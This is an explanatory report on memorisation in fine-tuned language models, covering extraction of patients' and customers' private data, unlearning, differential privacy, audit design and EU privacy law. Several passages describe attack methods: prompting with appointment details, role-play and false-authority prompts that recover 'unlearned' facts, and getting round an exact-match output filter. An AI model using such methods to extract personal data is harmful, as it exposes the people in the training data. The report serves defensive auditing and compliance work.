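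Within one set of runs, though, a secret's copy count predicted leaks much better than membership scores did. Going by the rates in the table, the count alone separates Llama's leaked secrets from the others with an AUC of about 0.96, against 0.70 for the best membership score. A developer who wants to know which customers are most exposed should start by counting the copies of each customer's secrets.

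Noor and colleagues tested only small models and fine-tuned them with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Larger models or full fine-tuning might leak at lower counts. The attacks were also simple, with one greedy attempt or ten random samples per secret.

### What clipping and differential privacy achieved

Noor and colleagues tested DP-SGD and also clipping without the noise, since clipping alone reduces accuracy only slightly. Its effect on leakage was uneven. At ten copies, clipping cut Llama's leak rate from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at fifty copies Llama still leaked everything. VaultGemma's rate at fifty copies hardly changed, and Gemma 3 1B's rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

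With the noise added, at ε = 5, none of the 9,600 tests extracted a secret. The tests covered 800 secrets in three runs of each of four models. Drawing ten random samples per secret also recovered none. This is strong evidence, but it is weaker for heavily repeated secrets. Only 80 of the 800 had fifty copies, so the true leak rate at that count could still be as high as about 4% for any one model.

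The price was accuracy. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, guessing scores about 33%. The fine-tuned models scored as follows:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

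VaultGemma did no better than guessing, and a model that has learned so little from its training data can be expected to leak little of it. The result for Gemma 2 2B is more persuasive because, in the runs with settings chosen for each model, Gemma scored 79.2% at ε = 5 and still leaked nothing at any count tested.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans. They then tried to extract people's names by prompting the models with the 50 tokens before each name and the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name 46 times on average after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 times after DP-SGD. The team concludes that measurable leakage persists under the strongest privacy methods.

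I read the result more favourably, because the Llama model produced the right name 25 times before any training on these private records. A common name is easy to guess from its first letter. DP-SGD therefore seems to have removed nearly everything that fine-tuning added. The baseline also matters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which produced 83 right names before fine-tuning, 48 after it and 50 after fine-tuning with DP-SGD. We can therefore learn almost nothing about that model's memorisation from the count.

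### When the number of copies misleads

Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency in the summaries was a poor predictor of how often they extracted it, explaining less than a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.237). Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate tenfold.

Differences between the two experiments probably explain why this result seems to contradict Noor and colleagues' findings. Szep and colleagues counted a name whenever the model produced it, even after somebody else's prefix, so common names scored well without any memorisation. The names also appeared only in the text the models read, never in the answers they learned to write. Noor and colleagues' models had to produce each secret as the answer to a question that didn't reveal it.

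*Unmasking the Secret Code*, by researchers at OpenAI, shows that fine-tuning does little to store a secret in a model's weights if the model can copy it from the input. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to sort banking queries by topic. The queries featured 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference that the model had to include in its answer. When the reference was visible in the query, its median exposure stayed below 1.2 even with 64 copies, about the level of an unseen number. Only 16 copies were enough to reach the maximum of 13.3 when the researchers blanked the reference out of the query.

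A bank therefore runs less risk of memorisation if it fine-tunes a model to summarise customer files than if it trains the model to answer questions without the file. The clinic runs the higher risk if it trains on letters as plain text, because the model then has to predict Marta Ilves's address from a signature that doesn't contain it. But the researchers warn that including the secret in the input doesn't guarantee that the model won't memorise it. The model memorised the secret more when the input contained it in coded form than when it could simply copy it.

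Edited copies of a passage can also add to memorisation. This matters for medical records because doctors often carry text forward from one note to the next and change a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages in training data along with altered versions. In all four models they tested, a version with 10% of its tokens replaced added at least 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy did. With half the tokens replaced, the figure was still 13% to 19%. Ten lightly edited notes may therefore have about the effect of six exact copies, but a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

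### What an appointment reminder can reveal

Most extraction tests give the model the text just before the secret, which few attackers have. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) instead based their tests on what people around a patient might know. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, for three passes on 378,035 notes from American family practices, with names left in. The notes covered 26,948 patients, an average of about 14 notes per patient, all with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

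The team asked the model for a note about a patient and checked whether it revealed any of six conditions, including HIV, depression and a past abortion. To separate memory from guesswork, they ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data:

| What the attacker knows | AUC for the diagnosis | Advantage over patients not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts such as age, sex and occupation | 0.53 | 0.00 |
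| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Public facts, name and some medication | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row contains nothing medical, and anyone who sees an appointment reminder might know most of it. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own records, drawn from nearly three different notes on average. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

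Those two figures need careful interpretation. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated them only from outputs that mentioned the condition, on average about a third of all outputs. Nearly half of the test patients had the condition, whereas under 1% of the patients in the training data had HIV. The model was right whenever it attributed HIV to a patient from appointment details, but in an ordinary practice even rare errors would make up a much larger share of such outputs. The notes also still contained names, and the team tested a base model with no assistant training.

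A raw count of copied text would have exaggerated the harm, because about 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms that the patient didn't have. But 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes, so carrying text forward from note to note probably made the leakage worse.

An attacker who has part of a record can extract more of it from a model fine-tuned on that record. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Yale fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses, then prompted them with the openings of notes. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. The team also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other sensitive details, such as family relationships, which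 fall outside the standard definition of protected information. In a separate experiment, up to 87% of what a model had memorised from medical texts survived later fine-tuning, so an auditor who tests only for the most recent dataset could miss data memorised earlier.

Attackers may not need to write in the language of the records. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English web passages into Italian, Spanish, French and German, then prompted models with them to extract the email addresses, telephone numbers and social media handles in the originals. The models still produced some of these details, and those with better command of several languages did so more often. They produced far fewer when the team paraphrased the passages, even in English. The experiment tested pre-training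 data, not fine-tuning data, and a translated passage can still contain a name from which a model could guess an address. Even so, the results give a clinic whose patients speak two languages a reason to test its model in both.

### A large dataset can protect most patients

Not every medical model leaks like this. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (50 million parameters) on the coded histories of 228,508 hospital patients. Each history was a sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results, with no free text. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of every history and tested whether the model could recover it from the rest of the history.

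Stibbe and colleagues could barely distinguish patients in the training data from others. The AUC peaked at 0.549, where 0.5 is chance, although the published batch size and number of steps imply several hundred passes over the data. Prompts containing the shortest part of a history that identified a patient drew out depression diagnoses no more often for training patients than for others. The test could detect strong memorisation, because a model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered nearly every label.

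The contrast with Ronaghi and colleagues' results could come from the size of the model, the amount of data per parameter or the difference between codes and prose. Nobody has varied these one at a time. The small control also differed from the main model in more than its number of patients, so it doesn't prove that a small dataset alone is enough. A hospital with 1,000 patients still can't assume that the reassuring result for 228,508 patients applies to its own model.

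### The patients an average hides

A few people can also be at very high risk even when the average risk is low. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, examined models that make diagnoses from X-rays, skin photographs, heart traces and other records. For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then used the same kind of comparison as LiRA to score how reliably an attacker could identify each record as training data. A patient's score was the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

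The attack did little better than guessing across whole datasets, but it was almost always right for a few patients, and larger models exposed more of them. In the skin photographs, where the team had to treat each image as a separate patient, the share of patients for whom the attack had an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero in the smallest model to about one in ten in the largest.

The most exposed records also came disproportionately from smaller groups. In a set of emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1% more than twice as often as in the full dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often. In breast scans, findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records.

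These were membership tests on models that output a diagnosis, and Knolle and colleagues leave open whether extraction follows the same pattern. Membership scores predict extraction poorly, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a model that writes letters. Audits of text models should still report results in the same way, because repetition creates unequal risk in those models too.

### An audit that counts people

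For Tarnfield's own model, the engineers could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Count copies per person.** They link each patient's letters by patient number and count how many contain each secret, such as a telephone number or diagnosis. They include edited copies and note how many passes training will make.
2. **Hold some patients back.** They choose patients at random and leave out all of their letters, so that they have real people to compare with.
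3. **Plant invented patients at the same counts.** If real patients have between 1 and 60 letters, the invented ones should cover that range in similar proportions, because heavily repeated canaries can raise the exposure of rare ones. The secrets should appear in the same places as real ones do.
4. **Spread the canaries through training.** In the banking experiment with a constant learning rate, eight copies near the end gave a median exposure of 13.3, against 3.7 near the start. With a learning rate that fell during training, the order reversed, to 1.3 and 8.8.
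5. **Attack with realistic knowledge.** They try a name alone, then the details on an appointment reminder, then the opening of an old letter.
6. **Repeat the attacks on the original model and the held-back patients.** This shows how many hits are guesses.

*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) suggests sorting leaks by how much the attacker must already know and how sensitive the leaked information is, so that a telephone number and an HIV diagnosis would not count equally. Hospitals whose models work on coded histories can start with the free toolkit that Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues describe in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025).

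Suppose that the engineers test 10,000 patients' telephone numbers using only what an appointment reminder shows, and get these results after subtracting guesses. The figures are invented:

| Letters containing the number | Patients | Numbers leaked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 8,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 3–9 | 1,700 | 17 | 1% |
| 10–19 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 20 or more | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 107 | 1.1% |

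Few patients have a risk close to the 1.1% average. Patients in the last row have an 80% chance of a leak, and they are probably among the sickest, since people who see a doctor every week have the most letters. The report should therefore give the rate for each row, and for groups such as addiction patients or speakers of a minority language, alongside the average.

Results for small groups also need a margin of error. If a group has ten patients and none of their numbers leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 26%. The engineers can narrow that range by planting more invented patients with the same kind of letters, copied the same number of times, but only before training starts.

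## Repairing a leaking model and deciding on release

If an audit shows that the clinic's model outputs patients' telephone numbers, the engineers can change the data, the training, the finished model or the service around it. Repairs at earlier stages are more likely to remove the numbers from the weights, but they require more retraining.

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | How to retest |
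|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or mask records | The weights, once the developer retrains | Lost information and a new training run | Search the data for missed copies, then try to extract what was removed |
| Deduplicate | The weights, once the developer retrains | Lost data and a new training run | Compare leak rates by the number of copies left |
| Retrain with DP-SGD | The weights | Accuracy | Extraction, canaries and ordinary tasks |
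| Unlearn | The weights, often only slightly | Damage to related knowledge | Reworded and indirect questions, further fine-tuning, compressed versions |
| Train the model to refuse | The weights, but mainly the model's behaviour | Refusals of legitimate requests | Token probabilities and jailbreaks |
| Filter outputs | The output only | Wrongly blocked replies | Near copies and reformatted text |
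| Restrict access | What users can ask for and see | Inconvenience to honest users | Attacks within the limits, from several accounts |

### Changing the data

Deleting a record from the archive does not change a model already trained on it. The engineers have to retrain from a version that was not trained on the record. This is usually affordable if the record was only in the fine-tuning data, because they can start from the base model. If the base model was trained on the record, they have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the work.

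Masking keeps the record but replaces the identifiers in it, so that Marta Ilves's address becomes "[EMAIL]". This protects every address that the search finds, but it does little to protect the rest of the letter. Even without a name, a letter can describe an illness in enough detail for a neighbour to recognise the patient. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a test with records planted up to 64 times in fine-tuning data. Masking left the records about as predictable to the models as ordinary fine-tuning did. DP-SGD protected them better, as did having GPT-5.5 rewrite each record with privacy in mind. The test measured predictability, so it doesn't show how many records an attacker could extract.

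Maricato found no measurable benefit from deduplication, but More and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues warn that it could increase the risk. In their experiments, text unlike anything else in the data was one of the two kinds most at risk, and deleting a passage's near-duplicates can turn it into that kind. This is an inference from their results, and they did not test it. For personal data, the clinic would do better to limit the number of letters per patient than to look for identical letters.

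### Training with differential privacy

DP-SGD has the best experimental record of the repairs to fine-tuning, although some of Noor and colleagues' models lost much of their accuracy with it. They extracted nothing at either the stricter setting they tried (ε = 3) or the looser one (ε = 8). In Liu and colleagues' Enron experiments, DP reduced extraction, but lowering ε didn't reduce it by several orders of magnitude, especially not for ten-token strings, which are about the length of an email address. Within the ranges tested, using DP at all seems to matter more than the exact value of ε.

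### Unlearning often leaves the facts in place

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This usually involves a short round of extra training that penalises the model for giving the right answers or disrupts its internal representation of them. Unlearning takes far less compute than retraining, but so far it has often failed against attackers.

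Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors.
2. They used four unlearning methods to remove two of the authors, who had 40 questions between them.
3. A second model wrote prompts in eight styles, including role-play, false claims of authority and multiple choice. It reworded the ones that failed.
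4. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the truth it revealed. They counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

The best unlearning method scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard test that compares the model with one that never saw the two authors. Yet the attacks still recovered the facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Even a simple request for a full factual answer based on the training data worked at least 77.5% of the time. Plain questions in seven other languages recovered only 2.95%, though by a different measure.

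The recovery rates are probably too high. Gupta and colleagues did not attack a model that had not been trained on the two authors, so nobody knows how many answers were guesses. One fact they count as recovered, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, could be guessed from his name. A person checked ten of the automatic verdicts and found three wrong. In one of the three, the model had made up the jobs of the author's parents and still scored 0.739. But guessing can't explain every answer, since one supposedly cleaned model reproduced a 27-word sentence about the second author exactly. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), which announced the study, reasonably concludes that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover.

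Researchers at Anthropic found similar evidence inside the weights, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). They examined 23 models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for hacking. Some scored close to 25% on multiple-choice questions, as they would by guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons brought some of the suppressed answers back to the top. The clinic's engineers should likewise calculate the probability their model gives to each removed address.

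Unlearned facts can also come back when someone modifies the model. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 experiment in which four-bit compression restored a substantial share of the removed knowledge. An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on a few of the removed facts and see whether others return. 新智元 describes an earlier study, by Deeb and Roger, in which this restored accuracy on the other facts to 88% of its original level. Testers should report the scores before and after such an attack, because a small recovery may only mean that unlearning removed little. This was the case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), where models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing.

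*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five methods and most of the models tested, questions requiring several steps of reasoning recovered more information than direct ones. The clinic's testers might therefore also ask how to reach the records office at Jonas Reth's workplace, without mentioning Ilves.

Some newer methods do better. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes one called EASE, which leaked less than competing methods when attackers supplied true facts about the same author. One such exchange completely undid an older method. But the comparison covers only two attacks on 40 questions, which is too little evidence to justify releasing a model that once leaked patients' numbers.

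### Refusals and an added layer

Besides teaching a model to refuse, developers can train it to prefer original wording to copied text. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, ParaPO, on passages from books. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, about 20% of the passages were extractable within about 4.3 billion (2³²) worst-case queries. In a version with both assistant training and ParaPO, the share fell to 0.4%, and limits on access reduced it to 0.03%. These figures come from token ranks, so they are better evidence than a count of refusals, but they cover only exact copies. A developer that plans to publish the weights should also check whether a little fine-tuning makes the passages extractable again.

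El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, leave the existing weights alone. They insert a new layer just before the part of the model that turns its internal representation into token probabilities. The layer compresses that representation and, during training, adds noise to it, with the aim of losing exact wording while keeping the general meaning. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary layer in the same place. They counted the overlapping passages whose exact ending Llama 3.1 8B would produce with a probability of at least 0.001:

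| Book | Original model | With ordinary layer | With bottleneck layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The bottleneck helped with every book, but unevenly. For *Animal Farm*, the ordinary layer alone achieved about 70% of the reduction, so much of the effect may come from simply disturbing the model's output. The count also leaves out near copies, so the retest has to include them. The bottleneck made Llama about 10% slower and lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 64.0% to 59.8%, although Qwen3 8B lost almost nothing.

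El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the training data is harder to extract, not that it has been removed from the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can take the layer out again, so this repair suits only a hosted service.

### Filters and access limits

An output filter that looks only for exact matches will miss a lot of memorised text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had such a filter, and *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) shows how to bypass it. When a prompt used a different naming style for variables, Copilot produced memorised code in the new style and the filter let it through. The filter also missed some memorised code when the prompt was ordinary, widely duplicated text.

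For books and articles, a filter must therefore allow for small edits, as *Extracting books from production language models* does when it measures extraction. For identifiers, it should remove spaces and punctuation and convert spelled-out digits before comparing text. The testers can ask for Ilves's address in capitals, backwards or one character at a time. The filter also creates a risk, because the company has to store a list of everything it wants to protect. If a reply stops abruptly at the right address, the attacker may also learn that a guess was correct.

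Access limits, such as prompt caps, hidden token probabilities and fixed sampling settings, slow an attack. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5's interface as offering neither token probabilities nor control over sampling, and Gemini's as offering both. Prompt caps apply per account, so the retest should assume that an attacker has several accounts.

### Setting the threshold before the results

The company first decides which data the model must never output. For the clinic, this includes passwords, patient numbers, private telephone numbers and any diagnosis linked to a name. For novels, the company could limit the length of near-verbatim text, with no limit on standard phrases.

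The next decision is how many queries an attacker could realistically make. If an attacker can try Q times for one target, and the company accepts a chance τ of success, the probability of extraction on each try must stay below

p_z = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/Q) ≈ τ/Q.

Suppose a hosted service allows each account 1,000 prompts a day and the company expects to notice an attack within 30 days. That gives the attacker 30,000 tries. To keep the risk below 1%, p_z must be below about one in three million. If the attacker has ten accounts, p_z must be below about one in 30 million.

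This rule doesn't work for secrets as short as the four digits in Ilves's address, because blind guessing already exceeds the limit. For these, the company can only require that the model assign real addresses no higher probability than invented ones.

Publishing the weights removes the query limit and lets attackers fine-tune the model. A company that plans to publish them should not count filters, access limits or removable layers as protection. It should require that protected details be no easier to extract than invented details used as controls, both before and after a short round of further fine-tuning.

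### A worked decision

A hypothetical firm fine-tunes a model on support tickets from 200,000 customers, each ticket containing the customer's telephone number. Two per cent of the customers, or 4,000 people, appear in ten or more tickets. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64% of the secrets that appeared ten times. At that rate, the firm's model would expose 4,000 × 0.64 = 2,560 people.

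The estimate is very rough. At ten copies, the same experiment would give an estimate of 44 people for Gemma 3 1B and 3,524 for Gemma 2 2B. The estimate also leaves out customers with fewer than ten tickets, some of whose numbers would probably leak too.

The firm considers keeping one ticket per customer. Llama leaked none of the 200 secrets that appeared once, so the estimate for the 4,000 frequent customers falls from 2,560 to zero. However, finding no leaks among 200 secrets is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, which would be 3,000 of the firm's 200,000 customers. Gemma 2 2B leaked 0.8% of its single-copy secrets, which would be 1,600 customers. The firm can't approve the repair based only on someone else's experiment.

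One ticket may also contain several copies of a number, for example in a signature and a quoted reply, and a husband's ticket may contain his wife's number. If the archive holds 500,000 tickets, the repair discards 300,000 of them, and the model may become worse at handling recurring problems.

The firm therefore measures again:

1. It counts how often each number still occurs anywhere in the reduced data.
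2. It fine-tunes afresh from the base model, because further training of the leaking model could leave the old numbers in the weights.
3. It tests all 200,000 numbers, with prefixes from the deleted tickets as well as the remaining ones.
4. It tests one other private detail per customer, such as a debt or an illness, against 200,000 invented details of the same kind.
5. It repeats the ordinary accuracy tests and the rest of the red-team plan.
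6. It repeats the attacks on the compressed model and the hosted service that customers will use.

The first retest finds 35 telephone numbers, mostly from tickets that quote earlier messages. The firm masks all telephone numbers, fine-tunes again and repeats every test:

| Test | Limit set in advance | One ticket per customer | One ticket, numbers masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers extracted | None | 35 | 0 |
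| Private details with p_z above one in three million | None | 0 | 0 |
| Private details more probable than every invented one (open weights only) | Fewer than 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Support questions answered correctly | At least 80% | 84% | 83% |

The third limit is above zero because a few real details will outrank all the invented ones by luck. With equal numbers of real and invented details, the chance that five or more real ones do so by luck is about one in 32. The chance for 14 or more is about one in 16,000, so the model has almost certainly memorised some of those details.

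The masked version passes every test for a hosted service but fails the test for open weights, so the firm releases the service and keeps the weights private. If it still wants to publish the weights, it can retrain with DP-SGD, treating each customer as one record, and run the tests again.

### Writing the release memo

The firm should not write that the model contains no customer data. As Cooper and colleagues point out, failing to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from training. Nor should the firm describe a filter or a refusal as deletion. A memo for the illustrative case might read:

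> We will release support model 3 as a hosted service and will not publish its weights. We fine-tuned the model from the base model on one ticket from each of 200,000 customers, with telephone numbers masked. An earlier version, trained without masking, leaked 35 numbers. We tested every customer's number and one other private detail per customer. We extracted no numbers, and no detail exceeded our limit, which allows an attacker with 30,000 prompts a 1% chance of success. The model gave fourteen of the real details a higher probability than any of the 200,000 invented ones, so the weights probably hold some customer data. The result depends on the daily cap and the fixed sampling settings. An attacker with several accounts would have a better chance than our limit assumes. We did not test prompts in other languages. We will test again if we change the model file, the training data, the cap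 or the sampling settings, or if somebody publishes a new attack. The head of safety approved this release and can withdraw the service at any time.

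## What regulators and courts expect to be tested

The release memo for the support model says the weights probably hold some customer data. Under European law, that admission matters even if nobody ever extracts the data. None of the main laws on data protection, AI or copyright in the EU or the United States explicitly requires a developer to run an extraction audit, but several make the results of one important. The explicit instructions to test are in guidance, which a company can in principle ignore.

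### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a model isn't anonymous, the developer and any company that uses it need a legal basis for using it. They must also keep the model secure and respond to people who ask about their data or object to its use.

In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not, must both be "insignificant"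 for every person in the training data. The board doesn't define "insignificant" with a number.

For Marta Ilves's address, the reasoning from test to legal conclusion would go like this:

1. The address identifies her, so it is personal data.
2. Training may have left it "absorbed" in the weights. The board treats information encoded in this way as personal data if somebody can recover it by reasonable means.
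3. The model completes the address from her signature but doesn't complete invented addresses of the same type.
4. The engineers ask who else could do this. The board's factors include cost, time, available technology and any extra information the person would need, such as an old letter from the clinic.
5. If a stranger could reasonably do it, the model isn't anonymous and the GDPR applies to it.

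One person is enough, so a developer can't prove anonymity with a low average extraction rate.

The third step may be stricter than the law requires. The board also counts personal data that a model has inferred statistically, and it wants evidence that no output relates to the people in the training data. Read literally, that includes Jonas Reth's address even if the model inferred it from his name. The engineers should therefore record correct guesses as well as memorised addresses.

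Showing that a model is anonymous is much harder. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. Its examples of attacks are attribute inference (working out a missing detail about someone), membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to its training data) and reconstruction. A model could therefore pass an extraction audit and still fail a membership inference test.

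Regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the model, authorized or not, could do, so output filters alone are not enough. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

The developer has to produce the evidence. Its records should ideally include the threat model, the test results, and details of who tested the model, when and how. If a regulator can't confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty under the GDPR to demonstrate compliance. The European Data Protection Board's opinion is only guidance and doesn't bind companies directly. But the GDPR allows the board to issue a binding decision when a national regulator disregards one of its opinions, so developers should expect regulators to follow it.

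A developer doesn't have to prove that its model is anonymous if it accepts that the GDPR applies. Holding personal data in a model isn't unlawful in itself, but the developer would still need to know what the model leaks to keep it secure. A company that deploys someone else's model has to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't build it by processing personal data unlawfully.

### The French regulator's method

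France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's opinion into a procedure, announcing the guidance in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The version in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026) is more explicit about testing than the opinion. Under this guidance, anyone who trains a model on personal data should analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model, and in most cases the analysis should include the results of attacks on it.

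The developer looks for warning signs that a model needs attacking. Several match the causes of memorisation that researchers have measured, such as duplicated records, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. Others include rare records, training without differential privacy, and published attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough to require a test, and the absence of all of them doesn't prove that a test is unnecessary. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that trains a language model on unaltered text from the internet, and concludes that it has to test.

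The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks. In its example, a hospital takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, in which codes or invented names replace the real ones. Simple prompts extract some personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there if it assumes that an attacker could extract the medical data just as easily. Or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. Stopping takes less work, but the hospital then has to protect the model as if it readily leaked patients' records.

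The CNIL also accepts that a product can be anonymous even if the model inside it isn't. If the product prevents all direct access to the model, and its filters and access limits are good enough, use of the product may fall outside the GDPR. The provider must always support that claim with attack tests. The support firm in the worked decision might make this claim for its hosted service, from which it extracted no numbers, but its admission that an attacker with several accounts would have a better chance would weaken the claim. It could hardly make the same claim for the weights.

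The CNIL recommends that providers recheck a favourable test result as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the provider has to consider whether this is a data breach. It must report a breach to the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. A provider that tested properly and couldn't have foreseen the new attack may not be at fault, but in serious cases the CNIL may still require it to retrain or remove the model.

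Regulators don't yet have a standard test. *PANAME*, from the regulator CNIL, describes an 18-month project with France's cybersecurity agency and two other public partners to build a software library that would unify how people test models for privacy. The partners plan to make at least part of it open source.

### Changes to the GDPR under negotiation

The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

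The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have taken some models outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused. If they prevail, the board's reasoning about anonymity should largely stand.

However, their text would make it easier to justify training on personal data. A new Article 88bis would let developers rely on their "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. noyb's *AI*, a statement from the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, objects that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the article adds no real safeguards. KIberblick instead interprets the article as still requiring developers to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

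The most important part of the member states' text for testing is the rule on health records and other sensitive data. A developer could have such data in its training set only as an incidental leftover. It would have to delete any it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The rule, as KIberblick describes it, doesn't mention extraction tests, but a developer could hardly show that it had kept a diagnosis out of the outputs without trying to extract it.

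Two other changes would relax the rules. Companies would have to report a data breach only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. A leaked diagnosis would probably still have to be reported, but a leaked office number might not. Pseudonymised records would stop counting as personal data for a company that couldn't identify the people in them, unless it was processing the records on someone else's behalf. The records would become personal data again if the company passed them to somebody who could identify those people. A developer that published a model trained on such records would be making it available to people who might recognise the patients, such as their neighbours.

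### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies separately from the GDPR. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval in June of amendments that postponed some later deadlines.

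Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they tested the model and what they found, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The article doesn't mention memorisation.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers must test for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. A mass leak of medical records might qualify, but a leak of one person's telephone number almost certainly wouldn't.

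The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Privacy leaks aren't among them. The copyright chapter is more relevant because signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected works from the training data. The promise covers models they supply to other companies as well as their own products.

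The chapter doesn't tell signatories to measure extraction, although they would need to measure it to know whether the safeguards work. It also covers the model's outputs rather than the contents of its weights, so a hosted service might satisfy it with a good filter.

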